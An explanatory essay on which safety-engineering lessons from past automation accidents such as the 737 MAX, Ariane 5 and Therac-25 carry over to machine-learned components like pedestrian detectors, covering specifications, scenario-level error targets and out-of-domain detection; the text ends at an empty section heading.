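# Which lessons from conventional automation failures apply to machine-learned components

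## Past automation accidents and what makes learned components different

Engineers have used software to control aircraft, trains, medical machines and power plants for decades. They developed rules for making it safe, often after an accident had exposed a gap. The rules cover which sensors to trust, when to sound an alarm, how much to test and who should approve the result. Engineers developed them for conventional software, whose behaviour people write out as explicit instructions, usually from written requirements. Engineers now also use learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Nobody writes the instructions by which the network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post, so a rule that relied on someone having written them may no longer work.

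The old rules have a good record. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, the worldwide rate of fatal airliner accidents fell from about 4.2 per million flights in 1977 to less than 0.4 in 2017. Many safety experts credit automation with part of that decline, although it also contributed to several crashes.

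### How engineers build conventional safety-critical software

A system is safety-critical if its failure can harm people, property, or the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee, defines safety risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so under this definition a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates.

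Work therefore starts with hazard analysis. In civil aviation, engineers list the functions an aircraft must perform and ask what would happen if each one failed. The severity of the consequence determines the assurance level, which is the rigour required of a component under a standard. Aviation's levels run from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other European organisations, describes the next steps. Engineers assign each function to a system and decide whether that system needs a backup. They write the requirements and check that these are the right ones (validation). Then they build the system and check that it meets the requirements (verification).

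Conventional software assurance depends mostly on the specification, a written statement of what a component must do for every input it may receive. Engineers break broad requirements into narrower ones until a programmer can write code for each. They link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it. Reviewers check the code against the requirements. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If some code never ran, either the tests or the requirements have a gap, or the code should not be there. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87* (2020), a joint project report by members from Airbus, Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others, explains that this double check supports the claim that the software does what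 its designers intended and nothing else.

In aviation, engineers estimate how often hardware will fail, but they do not do this for software. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute describes the working assumption that design errors in software will not contribute to a hazard if the team follows the process required by the assurance level. Confidence in conventional software therefore comes mainly from the process used to develop it, and does not extend to a component developed in some other way, however well that component performs.

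In many industries, the developer assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That use includes the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which the system is approved.

### The accidents behind the rules

Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pitched steeply up. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, whenever a single sensor measured too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the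 nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA (2020) found that MCAS reset each time a pilot corrected the trim and released the switch, then pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The agency grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return on 18 November 2020. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributes the 346 deaths to design flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. It also criticises a cockpit alert that did not work, crew training that left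 out MCAS, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff for certification.

MCAS had no learned components, and its code was not at fault. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on software failures and how to prevent them, says that MCAS performed as designed and attributes the problem to the design and its integration with the rest of the aircraft. A reviewer comparing the code with its requirements could have approved it. The crashes offer lessons about choosing requirements, trusting sensors and dealing with people, which is one reason to think some of these lessons might apply to software of any kind.

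Engineers cite three older accidents almost as often. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients after its maker replaced hardware interlocks with software checks that contained errors. Engineers concluded that software should never be the only barrier between a fault and a person. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch when guidance software reused from Ariane 4 could not handle a value larger than any Ariane 4 flight could produce. Engineers concluded that reused software needs fresh testing for its new conditions. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The confused crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the sea, killing 228 people. Engineers cite that crash to argue that people must be able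 to understand the situation and take over the moment automation hands back control.

### How a learned component is made

To make a pedestrian detector, developers collect camera images, and people label them by marking where each pedestrian is. Developers then clean the data and often add altered copies, with different lighting or parts of the picture masked, to make the data more varied. They choose the network's structure, such as the number of layers of computing units. They also split the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate networks, and a test set that they hold back until the end.

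In symbols, the training set is a list of n pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and uᵢ its label. The network computes a function h(x; θ), where θ stands for its weights, which may number in the millions or billions. A loss function L measures how wrong an output is: a missed pedestrian, a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, a box drawn in the wrong place. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss small:

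(1/n) × [L(h(x₁; θ), u₁) + … + L(h(xₙ; θ), uₙ)]

The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over many passes through the images. Developers then freeze the weights, measure the model's performance on the test set, try the system on a closed course, and release it for a defined operating domain. They can later retrain the model with images from the field to produce a new version.

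A trained network is always an approximation. Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the true relation between images and pedestrians, the training images are only a sample of what the network will encounter on the road, and the search may stop at weights that are good but not the best available. Even a network with zero loss on its training images is not guaranteed to perform well on new ones.

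The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a 2019 image classifier with a common safety target of one failure in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy is per image while such safety targets are usually per hour of operation, and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames. But the gap is so wide that the committee does not expect existing learning methods to close it alone, so the rest of the system has to tolerate a component that is sometimes wrong.

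### Three differences

A learned component has no full specification. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would even be. One can write "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but the difficulty is in defining "pedestrian" to cover cases such as a child behind a parked car, a person in a wheelchair, or someone carrying a mattress. In practice the training examples replace the written statement, and the National Academies describe them as the component's specification. The aerospace group denies that they are an adequate one, because a training set may be incomplete, nobody can guarantee that it represents future inputs, and it leaves open what should happen in cases it does not contain. The two positions are compatible if one reads the first as a description of current practice and the second as a judgement on it. The judgement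 seems right. A reviewer can read a written requirement to check whether it covers wheelchairs, but someone would have to search a million images to check the same thing, and even then would not know what the network had learned from them.

A neural network also has no logic that a reviewer can follow. Anyone with access to the network can print out its weights, but they do not describe intended behaviour. No particular weight exists because of a requirement about wheelchairs, so engineers cannot trace the code back to requirements, and they lose their usual evidence that the software does only what they intended. Structural coverage also becomes meaningless, because a typical network runs nearly the same arithmetic on every image. These problems come from large neural networks more than from learning as such. Decision trees are also learned from data, but Delseny and colleagues point out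 that a person can read a tree's decisions from root to leaf and turn them into ordinary software requirements. Developers can rarely use decision trees for camera images, because neural networks perform far better on them.

The space of possible inputs has no useful boundary either. An angle of attack is one number with a known physical range, and engineers can test it across that range. A single high-definition colour frame is about six million numbers, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible frames. It is hard even to tell which frames the training data covers because, as the National Academies explain, every input in data of this kind lies far from every other. New things also keep appearing on the road. Engineers call an input unlike those in the training data "out-of-distribution", and a learned component cannot be relied on to handle such an input correctly or to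 signal that it has received one.

### Why a frozen network is not random

The contrast people sometimes draw between predictable and random software applies mainly to how learned components are trained. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic, which is a fair description of training. Developers usually start from random weights and show the examples in random order, so two training runs produce different networks. Once the weights are frozen, however, the detector is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and the same image normally produces the same output. Outputs can still vary if a system keeps learning in service, if it draws them at random by design, as many text generators do, or if computers round numbers slightly differently.

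Neural networks can be so sensitive to small changes in their input that their errors look random. Researchers have altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people see no change, and a well-known network then classified it as an ostrich. It will make the same mistake every time it is given that altered image. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute doubts claims of repeatability even for frozen networks, because nobody fully understands their internal states, but this confuses repeatability with predictability. Engineers can confirm that a frozen network is repeatable by running it twice on the same image, even though they cannot work out its answer to a new image by inspecting the network. Because of this repeatability, an investigator can replay a frozen detector's error exactly, but a second copy of the network offers no protection against that error when given the same image.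 The useful contrast is between written and learned behaviour, which Delseny and colleagues also draw when they distinguish behaviour determined by instructions from behaviour determined by data.

### How far conventional software had the same gaps

Conventional software has not always had complete specifications. MCAS met its specification, but that specification did not deal properly with a faulty sensor, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations. The software that failed on Ariane 5 was reused from Ariane 4, for which it was correct.

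Regulators have also approved components that share some features with learned ones. Delseny and colleagues discuss the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Checking the code is not enough because the filter's behaviour depends on empirical data, so a dedicated aviation standard prescribes the type and number of tests. Modern processors are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Regulators accept them because they have been in wide use for a long time and the rate of reported defects is falling.

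These precedents are of limited help. A Kalman filter has few inputs and contains an explicit model of the physics. A processor has a strictly defined instruction set and a history of use by a vast number of people, while a pedestrian detector does one job for one product and has no such history when it first goes on sale. Conventional and learned components therefore differ partly in degree, but the difference is very large for a neural network that works on camera images.

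### The lessons said to transfer

The Congressional Research Service sorted the policy questions raised by the 737 MAX crashes into three groups: cockpit interfaces and crew training, sensors and redundancy, and certification. Writers on AI have drawn lessons from all three and added a fourth group, the pressures inside the developing organisation.

- Interface design concerns what operators know about an automated system and how they can step in. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, an article drawing on the experience of clinicians and aviation experts, applies aviation's experience of misplaced trust to medicine. It recommends that doctors treat AI as a "digital copilot", train on realistic scenarios and keep up a minimum of unaided practice.
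- Sensor trust concerns how much a system should do on the strength of one reading. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) takes from MCAS the lesson that AI systems need several sensors and a human override. It also faults MCAS for being a static, rule-based system and calls for real-time corrective learning. That part is doubtful. Boeing's software fix compares both sensors, allows one activation per event and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, all without any learning, and the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute warns that learning in service could introduce behaviour that nobody has assessed.
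- Certification incentives concern who checks a product and what they stand to gain. The Congressional Research Service describes a potential conflict between safety and the commercial wish to deliver aircraft when manufacturers carry out certification work for the regulator.
- Organizational pressure concerns how competent people come to accept growing risk. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI developers with the organisations behind the 737 MAX, the Challenger space shuttle and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In all of them they find schedule pressure, past success taken as proof of safety, warnings that never reach decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight. They chose three disasters with unusually full records, and they acknowledge that such cases show how these mechanisms work and not how often they end in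 failure.

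## How to test whether a lesson carries over

Lessons about interfaces, sensors, certification and organisations came from machines that contained no learned components. Many of them rest on facts about those machines that engineers took for granted, for instance that somebody could read the code. An engineer who wants to know whether a lesson holds for a learned component can work through four steps:

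1. State the lesson as a causal mechanism. "Be careful when reusing software" is too vague to check. The statement has to cover what went wrong, why, and how following the rule would have stopped it.
2. List the properties of the old system that the rule relied on.
3. Check whether the learned component has each of those properties.
4. Keep the rule if the component has them all. Modify it if the same kind of accident can still happen but the usual way of preventing it no longer works. Drop it if it has nothing left to act on.

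Listing the properties is the hard part, because engineers seldom write down what they take for granted. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who once worked alongside builders of missile guidance systems and spacecraft sensors, offers a starting point in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). In his account, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will meet. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts, and they check those predictions against test measurements.

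### Reusing software outside its validated conditions

Engineers usually sum up the Ariane 5 failure as a warning not to reuse software outside its validated conditions. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how it happened. The unit that measured the rocket's movements came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had no use for it. The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large for the format and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.

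The developers knew that seven variables might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that physical limits or a wide margin would keep those values safe. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

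In this mechanism, software contains an assumption about its inputs, the assumption fails in a new setting, and past success discourages anyone from checking it. The rule relied on three properties. The assumption had a definite form that a reviewer could find in the code. Engineers could describe the new conditions in the same terms, as velocity over time. And the Board concluded that a test feeding the unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the problem.

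Learned components also depend on assumptions. Missy Cummings, who studies automation at George Mason University, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a fleet of driverless cars may get worse at detecting buses if it moves to a city with different buses. In March 2023, a car operated by the company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said a model had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected laser readings that located it correctly.

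This is much the same mechanism as on Ariane 5, but when a network has learned such an assumption from data, the assumption is not written in any line of code. Engineers also cannot be sure which features of the new conditions matter. Cummings notes that the time of day alone can change how a self-driving car handles a familiar stretch of road, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. Testing in the new conditions still helps, but passing is much weaker evidence than it would be if the assumption concerned a single number, such as velocity.

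The rule therefore still applies, but in a modified form that is harder to follow. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits. Nobody can write a complete one for a learned component, so its developers have to reconstruct the validated conditions from records of where the training and test data came from. They should treat a new city or a new camera as unvalidated until tests show otherwise. A reviewer of Ariane 5 could have looked for a conflict between the code and the trajectory, but for a learned component, failing to find a conflict is only weak evidence that none exists.

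### Finding the faulty line and fixing it

When conventional software misbehaves, engineers look for the faulty line and fix it. This method depends on being able to trace the behaviour to particular instructions, judge each instruction against its purpose, and correct the faulty one without changing anything else. The Ariane investigators were able to use this method. They recovered both units, read their memories, found the unprotected conversion and reproduced the failure in simulation.

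Investigators can also reproduce the error of a frozen network, but the other properties are missing. The error comes from the combined effect of a vast number of weights, none of which has its own purpose. Retraining the model to correct one mistake changes many weights and may introduce mistakes elsewhere. Cummings describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, the US road safety regulator had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. IEEE Spectrum reported that the cause was still unknown a year later.

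So engineers have to drop this rule for the network itself and find other ways to trace a failure. It still applies to the conventional code around the network, such as a program that resizes camera images.

### Looking for hazards in the whole system

Correct code is not enough to make a system safe. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, traced nearly all serious accidents involving software over a twenty-year period to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI, including that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Even when every part works as intended, the way the parts interact can hurt people, and engineers who examine each part separately will miss this.

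Leveson's method for finding such hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes its steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give, omit or mistime it, and how that could happen. For example, in a car with a pedestrian detector, it is unsafe to fail to brake for a person, and also unsafe to brake hard for a shadow when a truck is close behind.

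STPA requires the system to have a stated use and analysts to know what each part commands and senses, but they don't have to examine how any part works internally. A pedestrian detector in a car meets both conditions, so the lesson carries over unchanged. An incident that Cummings recounts in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) shows why the lesson matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped and waited for their remote operators, and traffic jammed. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible rule for a single car, and analysts who looked at one car might well approve it, but the hazard appears when a whole fleet stops at once.

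A general-purpose text generator is harder to analyze because it has no stated use until someone builds it into a product, so the analysis has to start from that product.

### The evidence that lessons transfer

Dobbe argues from cases. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US accident investigators found that the system could not identify a truck crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. In the Netherlands, authorities relying partly on a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of benefit fraud. In each case, people and institutions outside the software contributed to the harm, as one would expect from Leveson's lessons. But Dobbe does not compare these projects with others that used Leveson's methods, so the cases cannot establish that the methods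 would have prevented the harm. He also thinks it would be naive to expect the methods to apply straightforwardly, because AI systems' flexibility and the ways they fail make them hard to model.

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer asked about current practice, then introduced two safety engineering methods, STPA and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), spending about five minutes explaining each and ten minutes discussing it. In FMEA, analysts list the functions of a component and ask how each could fail. They score every failure for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores to rank the risks.

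The interviewees strongly agreed that both methods would give their work useful structure, but they had doubts about applying them. One said that for some future harms nobody could tell whether the chance was 10 or 90 percent, which is a problem for FMEA's scores. Another pointed out that functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries, which fits the four-step test. FMEA relies on functions that analysts can separate, so it should work better on the stages of making a model, such as labelling and training, than on the network itself. A product manager thought both methods were so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

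These interviews are decent evidence that practitioners consider the methods plausible, but very weak evidence that the methods uncover hazards, because the interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering and were giving first impressions. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning. Neither set of interviews could measure whether teams that use the methods have fewer accidents.

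Cummings compares self-driving cars with aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers took over much of the flying. She told Physics Today that during her three years on the computer-controlled F-18 fighter, an average of one person a month died, always because of problems between people and machines. Pilots were unsure whether they or the computer had control. Her research suggests that drivers will have similar trouble. In a four-hour simulated drive, people's brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even when they were doing the driving. Because this finding is about people, it should hold whether the software they use is conventional or learned.

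Ordinary track testing carries over as well. Cummings's team drove cars in automatic mode at an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour a couple of hundred times. They found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian, and they did not need to know how the system worked to find this. Her claim that neural networks are nondeterministic by design is weaker, because her example is a language model that answers the same question differently each time, whereas a frozen pedestrian detector normally gives the same output for the same input.

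### Doubts about the aviation precedent

In *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown*, Christopher Hart gives several reasons why aviation is a poor guide to cars. Hart formerly chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, and he discloses that he advised Uber after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. He writes that most aviation automation follows fixed algorithms, whereas cars will contain AI that learns from experience. Airlines generally give pilots new training when the software changes, but most drivers will get no training and never open the manual. He adds that flight simulators are realistic enough to replace real-world testing of automation, while streets vary so much that developers have to test in traffic.

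Hart's point about learning is weaker than it looks, because developers usually freeze a network before release, although drivers still face changed behaviour after each update. The other differences are real, but they are mostly reasons to modify a lesson rather than drop it. Carmakers lack aviation's simulators and crew training, but the mechanisms that cause accidents are still present. Hart himself cites one when he explains that a crash like Tempe was foreseeable because people are bad at monitoring a system that almost never fails. In an earlier article, *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* (2017), he listed many of the same differences and still urged carmakers to learn from aviation.

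Information sharing is the hardest case for that reply. Hart credits voluntary collaboration with an 80 percent fall in the fatality rate of US airlines since the mid-1990s. It worked because airlines, unlike carmakers, do not compete on safety. He suggests uniform minimum standards as a possible substitute, with companies competing over how to meet them.

A broader objection is that aviation's practices suit well-understood machines but would become a ritual in AI research. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had urged AI developers to adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, including specifications hundreds of pages long. Byrnes thinks writing such documents would be a waste of time for a future AI able to found and run companies, because nobody could specify what it should do on a given day, and it would be valuable because it could work that out for itself.

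Research on older technologies partly supports the objection. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that airliners are reliable because the industry changes its designs slowly and learns from the service record of many near-identical aircraft, not because of formal tests and calculations. Nuclear regulators follow similar procedures without a comparable record, and Downer does not think the procedures work for them. He writes about reactors, but developers who replace an AI model every few months would seem to have the same problem. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues add that following aviation's standards does not ensure safety without experienced people, and that a novel design can go beyond what those people know.

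The objection is a strong one against copying procedures without the reasons for them, but it is weaker against applying the reasons themselves. Byrnes himself calls the practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, and he hopes someone will find a way to apply them to advanced AI. His example is also the hardest case. A pedestrian detector is more like an airliner than a reactor, because it has a narrow task and a defined operating domain, and a large fleet of identical cars gathers experience quickly.

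A reader of Byrnes's essay argued for making narrow tasks of this kind highly reliable through engineering. Byrnes replied that a car's record on a warm, dry indoor track is weak evidence of how it will perform at high speed in cold rain. Another reader, citing Leveson, suggested that engineers need only specify the unwanted outcomes and the states that lead to them. Byrnes had already answered that nobody knows how to guarantee even "don't break the law". Much of this disagreement depends on whether something outside the learned component can enforce the limit. A speed limiter can do this for a car, but it is much harder to see what could do it for an AI that runs a company.

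Conventional engineering also has reviews that are mere formalities, because no finding would change the design. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that reviewers consider "the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". A team can guard against such reviews by agreeing beforehand which findings would make it change the design.

### The accidents people remember

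The four steps start from an accident, and the accidents engineers remember are a biased sample. People retell a famous accident for the lesson it illustrates and leave out the rest. Ariane 5 has become known as a lesson about reuse, but the Board also criticised the decision to shut down a healthy computer after any software error, and the absence of the real unit from full system simulations. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treats the accident as a case study in system engineering. The journalist Furniss reported that the project manager for the satellites on board complained that management had refused to approve a system test of the reused equipment. Each version supports a different rule. Dobbe warns of "root cause seduction", the habit of looking for one cause of a complex accident.

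Successes get far less attention than failures. The same software had worked on Ariane 4, and the Board noted that reviews in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures. Few people outside aviation hear about airliners losing all radio contact, because the planes don't crash. McCormick and colleagues describe how the crew keeps to an agreed flight path and controllers clear the airspace around it, following procedures that date from before the Second World War.

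Before relying on a lesson, an engineer should look for cases where people did not follow it and nothing went wrong, and cases where they followed it and had an accident anyway. There are probably a great many harmless cases of software reuse. Ariane 5 shows that reused software can cause an accident, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

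## Stating what a learned component must do without a full specification

ISO 26262, the safety standard carmakers follow for electronics and software, assumes that engineers can state completely what each component must do. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked each of the standard's software rules to see which would still work for learned components. They concluded that nobody could completely specify what counts as a pedestrian, because people learn such categories partly from examples and no set of rules includes every member while excluding everything else.

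They also judged whether each checking method that ISO 26262 recommends would still work without a specification or without readable logic, giving more weight to strongly recommended methods. Without a specification, only about half of the methods remain, even if engineers can read the component's logic. With a specification but unreadable logic, 97 percent of the testing methods remain, but only 26 percent of the verification methods, such as code inspection. These scores depend on the two researchers' own judgement, but they suggest that even a partial specification is worth the effort, because testers need it far more than they need readable logic.

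### What a training set leaves open

A written requirement such as "Report any object within 10 metres of the car" applies to every possible object. A training set covers only the images in it, so developers have to make an assumption about other inputs. The National Academies describe this assumption as a form of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. If a man is labelled at 20 metres and at 30 metres, the network should also detect him at 25. The assumption can fail badly, as it did when a network classified an altered image of a school bus as an ostrich.

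Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. A model can also learn the wrong thing from a training set whose labels are all correct. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Correct labels alone don't rule out snow as evidence, whereas a written requirement could do so in one sentence.

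### Writing down what can be written

Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers first ask whether they need a learned component at all. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they should program it. They cannot completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" instead, because laser and radar sensors with ordinary signal processing can do it. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian, but it may be hit from behind when it brakes hard for a plastic bag. The broader requirement is also not enough when the car has to tell obstacles apart, for example when it cannot avoid hitting one of two.

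Where learning is unavoidable, engineers should write the strongest partial specification they can. It might include the rules that nothing over 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is a pedestrian and that any upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is one. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that such rules hold with high likelihood, and exceptions are easy to find. A child on a parent's shoulders may exceed the height limit, and a mannequin in a shop window meets the second rule but is not a pedestrian. The second rule also relies on vague terms such as "leg" and "torso", which nobody can fully specify in terms of pixels either.

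Invariants are more useful. An invariant is a change to the input that should leave the output the same. If F is the detector and g is a change such as adding snow, then for every image I:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

Testers can check whether a pedestrian detector is consistent without defining a pedestrian. They take an image in which the detector found someone, add snow or shift the picture sideways, and see whether the answer changes. The rule that the answer should stay the same needs limits, since heavy enough snow will hide a person. A detector that never finds anyone also satisfies the rule, so developers still need accuracy requirements.

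### From operating domain to scenarios

The requirements for a learned component start with its operating domain. The National Academies give the example of a driving system that works only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Every condition that developers exclude removes situations the component would otherwise have to handle, so a narrower domain leaves less to specify.

Developers then divide the domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway, and specify the weather, parked vehicles and people nearby. The National Academies want this catalogue to be exhaustive, which is reasonable for a warehouse robot but much less so for a car. Ten features with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, so developers have to group them, and any group may combine scenarios that differ in important ways. The committee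 suggests that several teams write the requirements independently, and regards close agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence when the teams have similar backgrounds, because they may all forget the same thing.

### An error target for each scenario

With a catalogue, developers can set a separate error target for each scenario. This matters because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a pedestrian detector has an overall recall of 99.5 percent, which means that it finds 995 of every 1,000 pedestrians who are there. On unlit roads at night its recall is only 90 percent, and this scenario makes up 2 percent of cases. For 100,000 pedestrians, the figures are:

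| Scenario | Pedestrians | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit roads at night | 2,000 | 200 | 90% |
| All others | 98,000 | 300 | 99.7% |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 99.5% |

The detector misses one night-time pedestrian in ten, about 33 times the rate elsewhere. Night-time cases are 2 percent of the total but account for 40 percent of the misses. Raising night recall to the level of the other scenarios would increase overall recall only from 99.5 to 99.7 percent. Developers who watch only the average could also make the detector more dangerous at night without noticing. If retraining cut the misses elsewhere from 300 to 200 but raised those at night from 200 to 280, overall recall would improve to 99.52 percent while night recall fell from 90 to 86 percent.

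Ordinary training encourages this kind of trade because it minimises the average loss. The National Academies point to cost-sensitive learning as a remedy. Developers multiply the loss on each example by a weight w that reflects how much harm an error would do:

(1/n) × [w₁L(h(x₁; θ), u₁) + … + wₙL(h(xₙ; θ), uₙ)]

With a weight of 10 on night images and 1 on the rest, one missed pedestrian at night counts as much as ten missed by day. The weights don't guarantee good performance in any scenario, so testers still have to measure each one separately. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians would include only about 20 on unlit roads at night, and a detector with 90 percent recall would find all 20 about one time in eight.

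No formula gives the right target. According to the National Academies, choosing one means trading off the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

### The amount and variety of data

Developers also have to specify the training data for each scenario. They can estimate how much data they need to reach a target accuracy by training the component on increasing amounts and plotting the results, because the learning curve often follows a regular pattern. For example, if the miss rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, cutting night-time misses from 10 percent to 1 percent would take 100 times as many night images. A better sensor or a lower speed at night might well be cheaper.

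The data requirements have to cover variety as well as quantity. For a component that detects other vehicles, the National Academies suggest varying their height, width, colour and speed. For pedestrians, the list could include posture, clothing and how much of the person is visible. Reviewers can then check a requirement such as "at least 5,000 images of wheelchair users, a quarter of them at night" against the records. Salay and Czarnecki add that the data should include more examples of situations where an error would do more harm. The National Academies want a separate verification team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. None of this shows what the network has learned from the images, so regulators ask for further checks, such as those European aviation authorities call learning assurance.

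### Behaviour outside the domain

The requirements must also specify what happens when a car leaves its operating domain. Ideally, a detector registers this and the system will not operate. For the daylight freeway system, satellite positioning can establish which road the car is on, but judging light and fog requires a camera and probably a learned component. The National Academies warn that this component will also make errors, which could threaten safety.

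To train such a detector, developers try to "surround" the domain with examples of all the ways a car could leave it, then choose how sensitive the detector should be. Suppose a car spends one minute in every 1,000 outside its domain, and the detector raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other minutes. It will raise about ten false alarms for every minute the car is actually outside its domain. If the car stops on the freeway at each alarm, the detector itself creates a hazard.

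New kinds of object also appear inside the domain, so the National Academies want every learned component to have a novelty detector, whether it alerts a person or slows the car. These detectors are unreliable because networks tend to learn only the features they need for their task, and may not distinguish a new object from familiar ones if it differs in some other way. Developers can test both kinds of detector on held-out examples, but the results are valid only if those examples resemble future surprises, which nobody can check before deployment.

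The response is easier to specify than the detection because it concerns the car's own movement. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that the car slow down and move closer, but keep a very large distance if the object is new and might move. The response must be worded precisely, because slowing down is not always enough. Waymo recalled its driving system in May 2026 because a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. As an interim remedy, NHTSA records, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which in effect narrowed the operating domain.

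### Waymo's suspension from California's freeways

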